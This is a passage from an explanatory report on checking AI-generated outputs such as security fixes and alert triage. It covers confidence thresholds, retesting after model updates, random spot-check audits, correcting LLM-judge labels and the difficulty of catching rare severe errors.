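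The analysts in Khanna and colleagues' study wanted higher precision for prioritizing an alert than for closing one, which doesn't fit this reasoning well because a wrong closure is usually worse. Khanna and colleagues estimate that a review takes about an hour. If that hour costs $60, closing an alert that is 98% likely to be harmless makes sense only if a missed threat costs less than $3,000. The 98% is also an average over all the confident "benign" verdicts, so the least certain of them will be wrong more often.

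A threshold of 99.7% is hard to verify, because showing that a system meets it takes about 1,000 audited closures with no errors. Until a team has that evidence, fixed rules like Canale's, which send high-risk alerts to people regardless of the model's output, are safer than a confidence threshold alone.

### Measuring again after a change

A measured error rate applies only to the version of the system and the kind of input it was measured on. In Khanna and colleagues' study, benign precision dropped even though the system had not changed, and the researchers recommend continued monitoring and periodic recalibration.

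A model update can change the error rate even if the inputs stay the same. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be subtler and pass the gate more often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against assuming that a judge has the same error rates on different models' outputs.

After a model update, the team in the scanner example would repeat the tests of the model, the gate and the whole chain, but could keep the old result for the scanner. If the company starts using a new programming language, the team has to repeat all the tests. Until it does, the dashboard should mark the 77% as out of date.

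In some tests, Cambronero and colleagues accepted a set share of patches, those with the highest scores, instead of using a fixed score threshold. This method still works if an update shifts every score up or down. But the system would accept the same share even in a week when most patches are bad.

### Finding errors among accepted outputs

A team that reviews only low-confidence outputs will never find the errors in high-confidence ones, so it also has to review a random sample of the accepted outputs.

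Suppose the system accepts 800 fixes without review and people check a random 5% of them, or 40. If 4 of those are wrong, the team should expect about 80 wrong fixes among the 800. With so few checks, the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 185.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of weighting to adjust the review threshold automatically. An expert reviews every output below a confidence threshold and spot-checks the others with a fixed probability. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold, so that more outputs go to the expert, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. Over time, this keeps the share of errors that escape review near a chosen target, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, although poor scores lead to more reviews. The guarantee weakens when errors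 are rare, and it assumes that the expert is always right.

Confidence can also make an audit more precise. Choi and colleagues divided GPT-5.5's answers into confidence bands and simulated audits that drew random answers from each. With 200 checks in total, the estimate of overall accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when bands with more answers got more checks, and by 4.6 points when every band got the same number.

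### Limits of measurement

All of these tests require someone to know the right answer, which may take an expert hours to establish. A model can do some of the labelling if the team corrects for its mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the judge's error rates on outputs that people have labelled. The corrected share of right outputs is then:

(approval rate − approval rate for wrong outputs) / (approval rate for right outputs − approval rate for wrong outputs)

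In the earlier example, the gate passed 98% of the right fixes and 40% of the wrong ones, which came to 73.1% of all fixes. The formula gives 0.331 / 0.58, or 57%, which matches the true share of right fixes before the gate.

This correction often saves little work, because people still have to label enough outputs to measure the judge. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings of a model with a judge on text questions. The judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of them, even under ideal conditions. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna labelled test sessions as successes or failures with about 82% accuracy. One method of correcting its labels saved about 70% of the true labels but required 8,943 sessions, compared with 3,045 when all labels were perfect.

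Reviewers can also be swayed by the output they are checking. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of the materials in a security benchmark, reduced this risk by having reviewers recheck 90 tasks without seeing the earlier labels or the models' reports. The reviewers changed two labels. Experts who audit a fix have to see it, but the team can hide the model's explanation and confidence and mix in some fixes that failed the gate.

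The reviewers in that audit sampled 40 of the tasks labelled as having no inconsistency and found no errors. Zero errors in 40 tasks is still compatible with an error rate of about 7%. Rare, severe errors are even harder to rule out. If one fix in 1,000 opens a serious security hole, an audit of 200 fixes has an 82% chance of missing the problem.

Such errors can also account for most of the estimated cost. Say the average cost of a wrong fix was put at $2,000, but that figure left out a $5 million breach caused by one wrong fix in 1,000. Including the breach raises the average to about $7,000 and the threshold for acting without review from 97% to just over 99%.

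Auditing 200 fixes at $60 each costs $12,000, and a careful audit would probably cost more than an ordinary review. A company that receives 50 generated fixes a year could review every one for $3,000, so it has little reason to pay for an audit that might let it skip some of those reviews.
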